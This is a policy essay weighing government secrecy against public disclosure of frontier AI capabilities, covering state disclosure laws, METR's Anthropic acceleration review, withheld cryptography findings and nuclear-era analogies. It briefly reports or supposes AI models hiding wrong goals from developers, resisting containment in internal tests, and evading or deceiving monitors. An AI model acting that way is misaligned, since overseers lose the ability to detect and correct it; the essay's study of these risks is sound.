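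The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, is more concerned with what companies hide from the government. *Under the Radar*, which the institute published in July 2026, estimated that the best undisclosed models had been about two months ahead of public ones early that year. The federal review order of June 2026 covered only models that developers planned to release to outsiders, and the export controls that the Commerce Department briefly placed on two Anthropic models that month named only those two, not any successors. The institute proposed three ways to close this gap in oversight: extend the voluntary reviews to undisclosed models, require companies to give agencies access to them, or have companies report their best internal capabilities, perhaps monthly. The National Security Agency and the Treasury would be among the recipients. None of the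 three options includes a report to the public.

People who want secrecy from China generally also want more disclosure to the federal government. They see less value in disclosure to a state emergency office, and the least in public disclosure on a website.

A government with a secret superintelligence could abuse it, but Aschenbrenner thinks the realistic alternative, leaving such a powerful weapon with an unelected company executive, is worse. In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, he predicts that some form of government AI project will begin by 2027 or 2028. He argues that courts, Congress, and officers who refuse illegal orders have long kept the American military under control, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested." He rejects ordinary regulation as too slow for a crisis in which the facts change every week,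 but admits that he isn't confident a government project would be competent.

The comparison with the military is weaker than it looks, because Congress and the courts can check only what they know about. Much of the public argument over nuclear weapons took place after their existence was public knowledge. If a government hid the size of its lead in AI, it would be expecting Congress and the courts to supervise something most of their members had never heard of.

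Other critics reject the military framing. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Aschenbrenner's story "performative", meaning that treating AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous race he predicts more likely. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense institute RUSI, describes decisions about who may use frontier models as moving out of open politics and into national security. Barnett and Scher rate a U.S. national project low on the risk of misuse, since fewer people would have the technology, but high on the risks of war, loss of control over the AI, and lasting authoritarian rule. They would prefer an internationally agreed halt, which would require countries to see much of one another's work.

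### The case for disclosure

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, imagines a company that has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. Its leaders tell almost nobody because they fear a public backlash and don't want competitors to speed up, and they spend months using the system to build better ones. He guessed that companies at the time typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it.

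His argument against this runs as follows:

1. In a secret project, only a few dozen people can check whether the AI is safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials decides what to do about their findings.
2. That group will probably make serious mistakes. It is in a hurry, it would like to believe that it hasn't taken huge risks, and every outside expert it consults might leak.
3. Some mistakes are hard to discover, because a capable model with the wrong goals may try to stop its developers from noticing.
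4. Even if the model is obedient, the few people who control it gain unprecedented power over everyone else.
5. Rival governments will find out anyway.

He concludes that the public should know what the latest systems can do, that outside scientists should be able to study them, and that developers should have to defend their safety claims in public. He would still keep the weights away from terrorists.

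Internal use makes hidden mistakes more dangerous. If a company lets a flawed model do the research for its successor, the flaw may carry over into a more capable system before any outsider has seen the original. A company whose models do the work of thousands of researchers also needs fewer people to go along with its plans, so fewer people are in a position to object.

Kokotajlo doesn't think bringing in the White House would solve the problem. He expects company leaders to tell the president about the project themselves, because a president who first learned of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. Aschenbrenner relies on the government to control the people running the project, but Kokotajlo expects the government to end up on their side.

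Kokotajlo once opposed openness. He believed announcing progress would make rivals race harder, and that the best protection against a power grab was for well-meaning people to build AGI first. He changed his mind because he came to think rivals would race about as hard as they could regardless, and that even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

He draws the opposite lesson from the Manhattan Project. Its leaders hid the bomb from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. Both accounts can be true, since Germany seems to have lacked a figure that Fermi withheld, while the Soviet Union had spies inside the American project. Whether secrecy works today depends on whether China is more like Germany or the Soviet Union. Harris and Harris, who favor secrecy, think it is more like the Soviet Union.

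Still, the claim that rivals will know anyway has limits. Spies get partial information and can't always tell whether it is true, while a published report is free and its publisher can face penalties for lying. The claim also applies best to a country with excellent spies. Terrorist groups, smaller states and competing American companies might learn a good deal from a public announcement because they couldn't have stolen the information.

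Kokotajlo's proposals go well beyond current law. In the AI Futures Project version of the essay, he suggests that once a company's models reach a set score on certain tests, it should publish the results of its best internal systems. The company would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still uses internally. It would also publish a "safety case", a document explaining why it believes it isn't endangering the public, and let its employees criticize that document on social media without approval.

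He thinks these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to studying the models' safety. He offers no calculation for the figure, and says he is less sure of his particular policies than of the general argument. He accepts that some dangerous people would learn some things sooner, but thinks project leaders and officials will tend to exaggerate the harm, partly because a safety argument does little to help a rival build anything.

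Current and former AI employees made a related argument in their June 2024 letter asking for a right to warn. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), Alex Turner and Amber Scorah apply it to the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. One commitment was to work with an independent outside evaluator. Days later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for such an evaluator. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. Koch and his co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, argue that under a voluntary system a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest." Their complaint is about commercial secrecy, and it applies to government secrecy only in the cases, which do occur, where officials also have something embarrassing to hide.

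Open-government groups start from a more general principle, that governments may have secrets but officials must justify each one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, Adam Marshall, a lawyer who litigates records requests for journalists, describes the core values of the federal Freedom of Information Act as releasing "as much non-exempt information to the public as quickly as possible." "Non-exempt" is a large concession, since the act exempts properly classified information.

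Secret rules can be a problem even when the models are not secret. A Semafor columnist, discussing the federal review framework that the White House withheld, observed that governments don't approve drugs or test cars by secret methods. Fortune reported that smaller developers worry that rules discussed with only a few dominant companies will favor those companies' closed models.

### The case for dividing the information

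Some writers think the public and a foreign rival mostly want different facts. Citizens want to know whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards work, while a rival wants to know how to build, steal or disable it. If these two kinds of facts are separable, and if independent inspectors with security clearances can honestly check the secret ones, the inspectors can tell the public their conclusions without revealing the details.

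One plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would do this with a scale of hazard levels. Federal science, defense, intelligence and health agencies would decide what makes a model dangerous and which safeguards each level requires, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish it. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as federal examiners do in large banks, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. The rules would be public, but only the examiners would need to see individual models' test results.

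People can accept that AI is a strategic asset and still want outsiders to check it. Richards and Arrington (2026) argue in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* that AI needs independent oversight because it has gone from commercial software to a strategic national asset. Arnold starts from the same premise but reasons toward classification. CSET took a view similar to Richards and Arrington's in its testimony to Congress, which held that protecting trade secrets and understanding the technology need not conflict.

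California's legislators enacted a mild version of this approach by requiring developers to publish some documents and send others only to the state. But they did not provide for inspectors with security clearances, and the state office depends mainly on what companies choose to write down.

Independent evaluators could fill that gap. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that giving them "employee-like access" was "a great idea", a remark that Koch and his co-authors quote against him. Evaluators with that access could tell the public whether a company's claims were true without revealing how its models work. This helps only if they are free to report bad news and the company's staff are free to talk to them.

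In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a version for a fully secret program. She takes no position on whether the government should run such a project, but suggests ways to make it less dangerous. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or block major steps, such as training a new model. Employees could raise safety concerns through a dissent channel that must resolve them, and a representative would speak for them to keep them anonymous. She would also protect employees who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, a looser standard than the "substantial and specific danger" in the existing law she wants to amend. Reports on dangerous capabilities would go to the project's leaders, auditors and risk monitors but not to the public, so her plan includes cleared overseers but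 no public conclusions.

The public would then have to trust people whose work it can't inspect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence." The public would need much the same kind of faith to accept a statement that cleared experts had examined a model and found it acceptable. Penalties for false statements would help, as would examiners who publish their methods and sometimes reject a model.

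The facts may also be hard to separate. Suppose a company discovers that its internal model can find unknown flaws in most widely used software. This is a safety fact, because a leak or a loss of control would put everyone's computers at risk, but it is also the most useful thing a rival could learn about the American lead. Aschenbrenner would tell federal officials and keep the result from everyone else. Kokotajlo would publish the model's test scores and the company's argument that it can control the model. A government that divided the information might announce only that the model had reached the highest hazard level for cyberattacks, and give the test results to examiners and the flaws to the software's makers. But China could still infer from the hazard level roughly how far the company had got. Dividing the information therefore protects much less if a government wants to hide the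 lead itself and not just the methods behind it.

### Two reasons to want federal law to replace state law

Many people who want federal preemption want uniform rules rather than secrecy. A large developer will soon have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, and other states may choose other deadlines and definitions. President Trump complained about a patchwork of state rules in a December 2025 executive order. Amodei said his proposal for a federal transparency standard would "codify what many major developers are already doing" (quoted in Arnold). Such a standard could replace the state laws and still require developers to disclose everything those laws do, or even more.

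The argument from secrecy is that states shouldn't handle this information at all. Zhang and Henderson report that critics of state AI rules thought national security questions belonged to the federal government. Someone who holds this view would object to a state disclosure duty even if all fifty states worded it identically.

The two groups would therefore support different laws. If Congress copied SB 53 into federal law and displaced the state versions, companies that wanted uniform rules would get them, but an official who wanted to hide the American lead would gain little, because the confidential reports would just go to Washington instead of Sacramento. If Congress instead exempted only secret models from state reporting, that official would be satisfied, but the companies would still face different rules for everything they sell. A politician can use the popular complaint about patchwork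 rules to win support for a law that mainly serves secrecy, so the text of a preemption bill matters more than its sponsors' stated reason.

### Where the three views disagree

Much of the dispute comes down to five questions, on which the three views make different predictions.

| Question | If secrecy should prevail | If disclosure should prevail | If the information should be divided |
|---|---|---|---|
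| How much would the required disclosures tell a rival state that it doesn't already know? | Enough to help it choose what to steal or sabotage. | Little, because its spies already know most of it. | Little from safety conclusions, but a lot from technical details. |
| Would a government have to override state law to keep its lead secret? | Yes, at least for the most capable models. | No, because the existing exemptions already protect legitimate secrets. | Only narrowly, if cleared federal overseers receive what the states would lose. |
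| Can employees still give effective warnings once the information is classified? | Yes, through official channels inside the government. | No, because those channels lead back to the people responsible. | Yes, if the channel leads to independent people with the power to act. |
| Does secrecy do more harm than it prevents? | No, because it protects the lead that gives developers time for safety work. | Yes, because mistakes go uncorrected and power gathers in a few hands. | Yes if nobody outside the project can check it, but much less if examiners can. |
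| Can cleared overseers replace public disclosure? | Yes, as they largely do for nuclear weapons. | No, because they are too few and too close to the people they oversee. | Yes for technical details, but the public still needs their conclusions. |

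## How much the required disclosures would tell a rival state

A rival would learn very little about how to build a frontier model from the documents that state laws require. It could learn more about how advanced an American company's work is, but the documents most likely to reveal that go to a few officials, not the public. Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy counts against disclosure laws only if disclosure gives a rival information it lacks. That depends on what each document contains and what a foreign intelligence service could find out without it.

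| Disclosure | Who sees it | What a rival could infer | How much is already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Everyone | Which dangers the company tests for and, in outline, how it protects its weights. Nothing about a particular hidden model or how to build one. | All of it, except redactions |
| Release report | Everyone | How capable a model on sale is and, from a series of reports, how fast the company is improving. | Most of it, since a rival can buy access to the model and test it |
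| Internal-use summary | Emergency services staff who need it | That an unreleased model exists, what dangerous things it can do, and perhaps where monitoring is weak. Several in a row would hint at the pace of progress. | That stronger internal models exist, but few details |
| Incident report | The same office, and possibly federal agencies, legislators and the governor | That a safeguard failed, which is a security weakness until the company fixes it. | A good deal about the Hugging Face break-in, but nothing if a company stays quiet |
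| Employee report | The attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company | Anything the employee knows, possibly including training methods and open security holes. | Usually nothing |
| Audit (Illinois, from 2028) | The auditor and whoever receives the findings | Capability, pace and weak controls, if a spy gets the auditor's files. Much less from a short statement of results. | Only what companies and evaluators have chosen to publish |

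A foreign intelligence service would probably want the internal-use summaries most. They can cover models that nobody outside the company has used, and by reading a year's worth, the service could see whether the company's worries were growing. But the company doesn't have to send test scores, and a careful lawyer could write a summary that revealed little beyond the model's existence.

An auditor would hold more sensitive material. The evaluation nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of its models, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the evidence behind the report that the public saw only in summary. This evidence came from internal tests of how well Anthropic's models do AI research, the company's monitoring of itself for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how its staff used the models. A rival state would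 have good reason to steal an auditor's laptop that held the originals.

### What Anthropic let METR publish

In the fall of 2026 Anthropic had to decide which facts about its progress would help competitors too much. It had let METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, work inside the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed employees and saw internal figures on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could say when Anthropic had redacted something.

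METR published the results on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main findings that survived:

- Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.
- Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
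- AI itself accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. METR called this a guess.
- The acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training.

Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), these redactions covered a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

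Anthropic had strong commercial reasons for secrecy, yet it disclosed how fast it was progressing and withheld the explanation. This supports the writers who want to divide the information, because it suggests that someone who knows the details can separate a conclusion about progress from the facts a competitor would copy. But Anthropic was protecting itself against other developers, and a government trying to hide the size of its lead would probably have redacted the speed first.

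The published findings also have some value to a rival. A Chinese laboratory short of advanced chips could learn that an American company had roughly doubled its pace of progress without speeding up the growth of its training runs, and that using AI to do the research was probably the main reason. Its managers wouldn't know how to do the same, but they would have a better idea of where to spend money.

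Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought outsiders should have known most of this already. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. But he also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that the assessment led many readers to expect powerful AI sooner. If it changed the minds of people who study the subject closely, it may have changed some minds in Beijing too. Some of the new information came from unreleased models' scores. Mowshowitz says that from the public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate.

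A smaller omission by Anthropic did more to mislead the public than to protect a secret. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in a private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was a factor just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it called a true factor above two plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The 1.97 figure would be almost useless to a rival but very useful to someone trying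 to judge whether Anthropic had reached that threshold.

### The withheld cryptography findings

Sometimes the result itself is the secret. In early December 2026 the public learned that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now used to keep messages, payments and passwords private. Nobody has said publicly which cryptographic methods are affected.

The news came out in pieces over four days. On Wednesday, December 2, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed the discoveries, and that recent advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) reports that a separate NSA notice called the discoveries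 "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information," and that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read when they can. A weakness that nobody can exploit this year therefore still endangers a message that must stay secret for twenty years. The NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

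On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but he wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and that Whitehouse referred questioners to the NSA when asked who had made it. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the Financial Times named OpenAI and Anthropic as the discoverers the same day. The companies confirmed this on Saturday.

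In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, promptly told the U.S. government, and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when." They have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. So the companies hold the findings, the U.S. government has what they reported to it, and at least one allied agency knows something about the matter. Neither the companies nor the officials said that anyone had classified the companies' own research, but the classified channel to London suggests that the government's account of that research is classified.

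A rival can still learn a good deal from these statements. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics rather than in programming errors that a software update would fix. They affect some methods in current use but not the new federal post-quantum standards, which narrows the search. The most useful detail is that two companies found them independently "in recent months," which suggests that another laboratory with a good enough model could find them too, without stealing anything.

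State disclosure law played no visible part in this. The models were unreleased, so no release report was due, and discovering a mathematical weakness isn't one of the four types of critical safety incident under California law. An internal-use summary might have mentioned the finding if the company had assessed it as a catastrophic risk, but the summary would have gone to a few state employees. The NSA and its partner agencies issued the public warning because the people who run vulnerable systems had to be told to replace them. To do that, the agencies had to reveal that a weakness had been found, though they could keep the details secret.

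The gaps in the warning left an "information vacuum" that people online filled with increasingly dire guesses, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Some feared that AI had completely broken RSA or elliptic curve encryption, two of the most widely used methods, and that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Meanwhile, experts said they had seen no evidence of this, as Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*.

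Online rumor is weak evidence of what a foreign government believes, since its intelligence service has better sources and more patience. But its analysts also had to explain an unusual event. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Newsweek that such a warning was "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). A foreign analyst who knew only that the NSA had done something rare and had declined to say why might reasonably plan for the worst.

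### Spies, departing staff and reporters

A disclosure does less harm if a rival already has the information or will soon get it another way. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be safely released. The main thing a rival could infer from a typical internal-use summary is that a powerful hidden model exists, and in this case anyone could read that in the news.

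Press reports are of limited use as intelligence because their sources may exaggerate and they are too vague for a foreign official to be sure which capabilities they describe. A signed filing to a state office would be more reliable because a company can be fined for lying in it. Someone in Beijing might therefore want the filing to confirm what they had already read in Axios.

A rival state can learn far more from theft than from the required disclosures. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Over about a year, he had uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on the chips and software Google uses to train AI, while he was involved with technology companies in China. California's incident form, by comparison, has four short entries. Rivals can also learn from products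 on sale. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which they could use to train their own.

These cases don't establish the Harrises' claim that Chinese intelligence has penetrated every leading laboratory. Ding's trial involved one man at one company, and Anthropic has an interest in portraying its competitors as imitators. But spies who were never caught don't appear in court records. The public evidence shows that theft happens and can yield technical detail, but not how often it succeeds.

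Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a researcher can move directly from one laboratory to a rival. The researcher may not take documents or reveal trade secrets, but will still remember which experiments failed. Some of these moves cross borders. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, named a former OpenAI researcher as its chief AI scientist in December 2025. This was an ordinary, lawful career move unrelated to any disclosure law.

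A state filing does more harm when a rival is less likely to learn about a hidden model from spies, staff or the press. To use invented numbers, if a rival has an 80 percent chance of learning about the model in those ways and an independent 10 percent chance of stealing the filing from the state, the filing raises its overall chance from 80 to 82 percent. If better company security cut the first chance to 20 percent, the same filing would raise the total from 20 to 28 percent, an increase four times as large. The best remedy is to protect the state's files to the same standard as the company's, which is much cheaper than protecting a laboratory.

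### What the Soviet Union gained from the Smyth Report

The United States published a great deal about the atomic bomb, then its most important secret. On August 12, 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government released an account of the Manhattan Project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to set officially what its scientists could and couldn't talk about. Smyth explained the physics, the ways of producing uranium and plutonium for a bomb, and the giant plants built to do it. He left out the bomb's design and much of the chemistry.

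Soviet publishers quickly printed tens of thousands of copies of the report in translation. It showed Soviet engineers which methods had worked on an industrial scale, and so where they were least likely to waste money. The Soviet leadership showed stolen documents to very few people, to protect its spies, but it could give a published book to every engineer who needed it. Kokotajlo's argument that rivals find out anyway does not account for this advantage of publication over theft.

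The Soviet Union learned far more about the bomb itself from spies than from Smyth's report. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, two months before the report appeared. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from spies. If he is right, even stealing the design saved only two or three years, and the published report presumably saved less.

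Smyth's report also gave something away through a deletion. The first government edition mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford from working. Princeton University Press left this out of the edition it published soon afterward, but the Soviet translation included it, so somebody in Moscow had evidently compared the two versions and noticed what the Americans regretted printing. A developer that deletes a paragraph from its published framework would give the same kind of hint. California's requirement to describe each redaction could do so too, unless the description is vague.

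The comparison with AI weakens the case for secrecy. No state requires developers to publish anything close to what Smyth published, such as an account of which training methods succeeded and which failed. METR's finding about computing power comes closer, but Anthropic allowed it voluntarily.

### What silence told Georgy Flerov

American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, visited the university library in Voronezh to check foreign journals for responses to a discovery he and a colleague had made two years earlier, that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. He found no responses and no other work on fission from the leading American researchers. Nor had they published on other subjects, as they would have if they had lost interest in fission. Flerov concluded that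 the work had become secret because the United States was building a bomb, and he told Stalin so in a letter that April.

Flerov's letter may not have changed much. Soviet spies in London had obtained British plans for a bomb in the autumn of 1941, and Stalin approved a new uranium program only in September 1942, after receiving reports from both spies and scientists. But Flerov had worked out that the American program existed, which was the most important fact about it, because he knew the field well enough to notice what was missing from the journals.

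The leading AI companies stopped publishing most of their training methods years ago, so a Chinese researcher learns little from the absence of such papers today. A sudden end to the safety reports would reveal more. If a company had published a framework and regular release reports for years and then stopped just after a government visit, any competent analyst would conclude, as Flerov did when American fission papers disappeared, that the work had become secret. An order stopping all such reports at once would hide which company was ahead, but it would still reveal that something had happened. A government with a lead to hide would do better to let the routine reports continue. The confidential filings don't pose this problem, because outsiders can't see them stop.

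### When a leading state gains from being seen

Hiding a capability works best when a rival doesn't suspect it exists. Once the rival knows about a program but can't measure it, secrecy can make the program look bigger than it is, because a government that fears for its survival would rather overestimate an enemy than underestimate one.

Soviet secrecy led the United States to overestimate the Soviet missile force. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and secrecy kept Americans from counting them. American intelligence agencies forecast hundreds of long-range Soviet missiles within a few years. By September 1961, they had used satellite photographs to cut their estimate of the launchers in place to between 10 and 25. Politicians had meanwhile been warning of a "missile gap," and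 the United States went on to build a far larger force than the Soviet one. Khrushchev's concealment gained him some prestige but also sped up the arms race.

In October 1961 the United States chose to reveal its nuclear lead when Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said publicly that American nuclear forces were much stronger than Soviet ones. This ended the Soviet bluff about nuclear strength and reassured allies, but a year later Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, and some historians think the exposure of Soviet weakness was one reason. Revealing a lead can deter a rival, but it can also provoke one that has a quick way to catch up.

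A state ahead in AI faces a similar choice about whether to disclose its lead, except that its rival may be able to catch up quickly by stealing the model. If the lead is smaller than the rival fears, as it may well have been during the cryptography scare, saying so calms everyone and does little harm. If the lead is large and the laboratory is poorly protected, thieves and saboteurs can learn from an announcement where to go. Even then, officials would mainly be protecting the size of the lead and the location of the model. A public framework reveals neither, but an internal-use summary might reveal both, so the national security case for guarding the state's confidential files is much stronger than the case for abolishing the public ones.

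## Whether secrecy would require overriding the state laws, and how it could be done

A government could hide much about American AI without an override, meaning a legal step that stops a state disclosure duty or whistleblower protection from operating. Developers can already redact their public documents to protect national security, and SB 53 does not require a public release report for a model that stays inside the company. Officials who only want to protect training methods or keep an internal model's test scores from the public therefore have little need for an override. They would need one to keep facts from the state itself, to have a company deny those facts, or to stop an employee from reporting them.

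### What would still conflict

The sharpest conflict is over reports to state officials. A company can't redact the incident reports and internal-use summaries it sends to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the government has classified a fact that belongs in one of them, the company can't lawfully give it to anyone who lacks a clearance. Careful drafting would often avoid the problem. The incident form has only four entries, and a company could write that an internal model had evaded its monitoring without describing what the model was for. Drafting doesn't help when the secret is that the model exists or that the incident happened. Even then, the federal government could clear two or three people in the state office, as it already clears some state police and homeland security officials, without overriding the state law.

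SB 53's ban on misleading statements conflicts with secrecy mainly when officials want a cover story. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, NASA announced that a weather research plane was missing. A frontier developer that told a comparable story about catastrophic risk from its models would break California law, even in a newspaper interview, because the ban covers more than official filings. Keeping quiet is lawful but gets harder once the company has to publish a report. If it implied in a release report that the model on sale was its most dangerous, while it ran a far more dangerous one in-house, the attorney general could call the report misleading.

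Employees who assess these risks may warn the state attorney general or a federal authority. Only warnings to the attorney general are a problem for a federal government that wants secrecy, because it can make sure its own officials have clearances.

Several legal routes could remove these conflicts:

| Route | Who can use it | What it reaches | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's contract clause | A federal agency and a developer, by agreement | Any part of SB 53 that strictly conflicts with their contract | No effect on other laws |
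| SB 53's equivalence clause | Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports | California decides, and can reverse itself |
| Classification under a contract | An agency with authority to classify | Work the company does for the government | Leaves out the company's independent work |
| Act of Congress | Congress and the president | Potentially every state duty and protection | Needs votes and time |
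| Invention Secrecy Act | The patent office, at an agency's request | An invention in a patent application | The company can choose not to apply |
| Atomic Energy Act | The Department of Energy, and the Justice Department in court | Nuclear weapons data, even from private work | Covers only nuclear subjects |
| Export controls | Mainly the Commerce Department | Transfers of models and technology to foreigners | A report to a state office isn't normally an export |
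| State secrets privilege | The head of a federal department, in court | Evidence in a lawsuit | Leaves the duty to report in place |

### The exceptions in SB 53

California's act already contains the easiest override. Section 5(d), in AGORA's copy of the act, suspends the law wherever it "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. The contract doesn't have to involve classified information, no senior official has to find that secrecy is necessary, and no federal agency has to receive the report that California would no longer get. An ordinary confidentiality term might be enough. Such terms are common, and one standard Defense Department clause forbids contractors to release even unclassified information about their contract work without approval.

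Without this exception, a federal contractor would normally have to obey a state reporting law. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court let North Dakota, over the federal government's objection, require liquor suppliers to report what they shipped to military bases in the state. By including the exception, California gave up a reporting power it would probably have kept.

The word "strictly" limits the exception. The legislature didn't define it, but it probably means that the company can't obey both the contract and the act. If the contract lets the company ask for permission to disclose, there may be no strict conflict until the agency refuses. The legislature also told courts to construe the act liberally in favor of its purposes, so judges should read the exception narrowly. A contract would conflict with the ban on misleading statements only if it required the company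 to say something false. A promise of silence usually wouldn't, because the company can honor both by saying nothing.

Section 5(d) applies to all of SB 53, including its whistleblower protections, so a contract could in principle override an employee's right under the act to go to the state attorney general. But section 5(d) doesn't suspend section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older California law that protects employees in general when they report legal violations to a government agency.

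Section 5(e) makes SB 53 yield to federal preemption. This adds little, since the Constitution already makes valid federal law supreme over state law.

The equivalence clause lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident reporting rule in place of California's. The federal rule must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's, but it doesn't have to require reports to California. A developer that wants to follow the federal rule instead must declare this to the office, and from then on a breach of the federal rule is also a breach of SB 53. California could therefore sue a company for failing to report an incident to the federal government, if the state learned of the failure. The clause covers only incident reports, so the duty to send internal-use summaries, which is in a different section of the act, would continue.

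Even a federal guidance document can qualify, but a secret one would be unlikely to qualify because the state office has to compare it with California's rule. The unpublished White House framework for reviewing models would have the same problem even if it covered incidents.

### Classification by contract

A contract can also give the government the power to classify a company's work. The agency attaches a specification that lists which information is classified and at what level, and the company must obtain security clearances for its staff and protect its premises. If a state then demands that information for an uncleared official, the company can't obey both governments, and federal law overrides the state's demand, even in states whose legislatures wrote no exception.

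A government contract lets an agency classify only the information the contract covers. An agreement to run a developer's model on a military network doesn't make the developer's past test results government property. But an agency could pay for the safety testing of all the company's future models to gain the authority to classify results it otherwise couldn't.

A federal secrecy contract requires the company's agreement. A developer that dislikes sending risk summaries to California may be glad to accept, since it would be paid to stop, and the state has no part in the negotiation. If a company refused, a president might try to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that has long let presidents make companies accept defense contracts, though Congress has to renew it periodically.

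An unclassified confidentiality term is in one way a greater threat to disclosure than classification. The ban on classifying information to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment doesn't cover ordinary contract terms, yet either kind of secrecy qualifies under section 5(d).

### Secrecy laws that reach private work

The Invention Secrecy Act would do little to block disclosures under the state laws. A secrecy order usually lasts a year at a time, carries criminal penalties for revealing the invention, and lets the applicant seek compensation. A company that received an order after applying to patent a new training method would have to leave the method out of anything it sent to California, but it could still report that a model trained that way had deceived its monitors.

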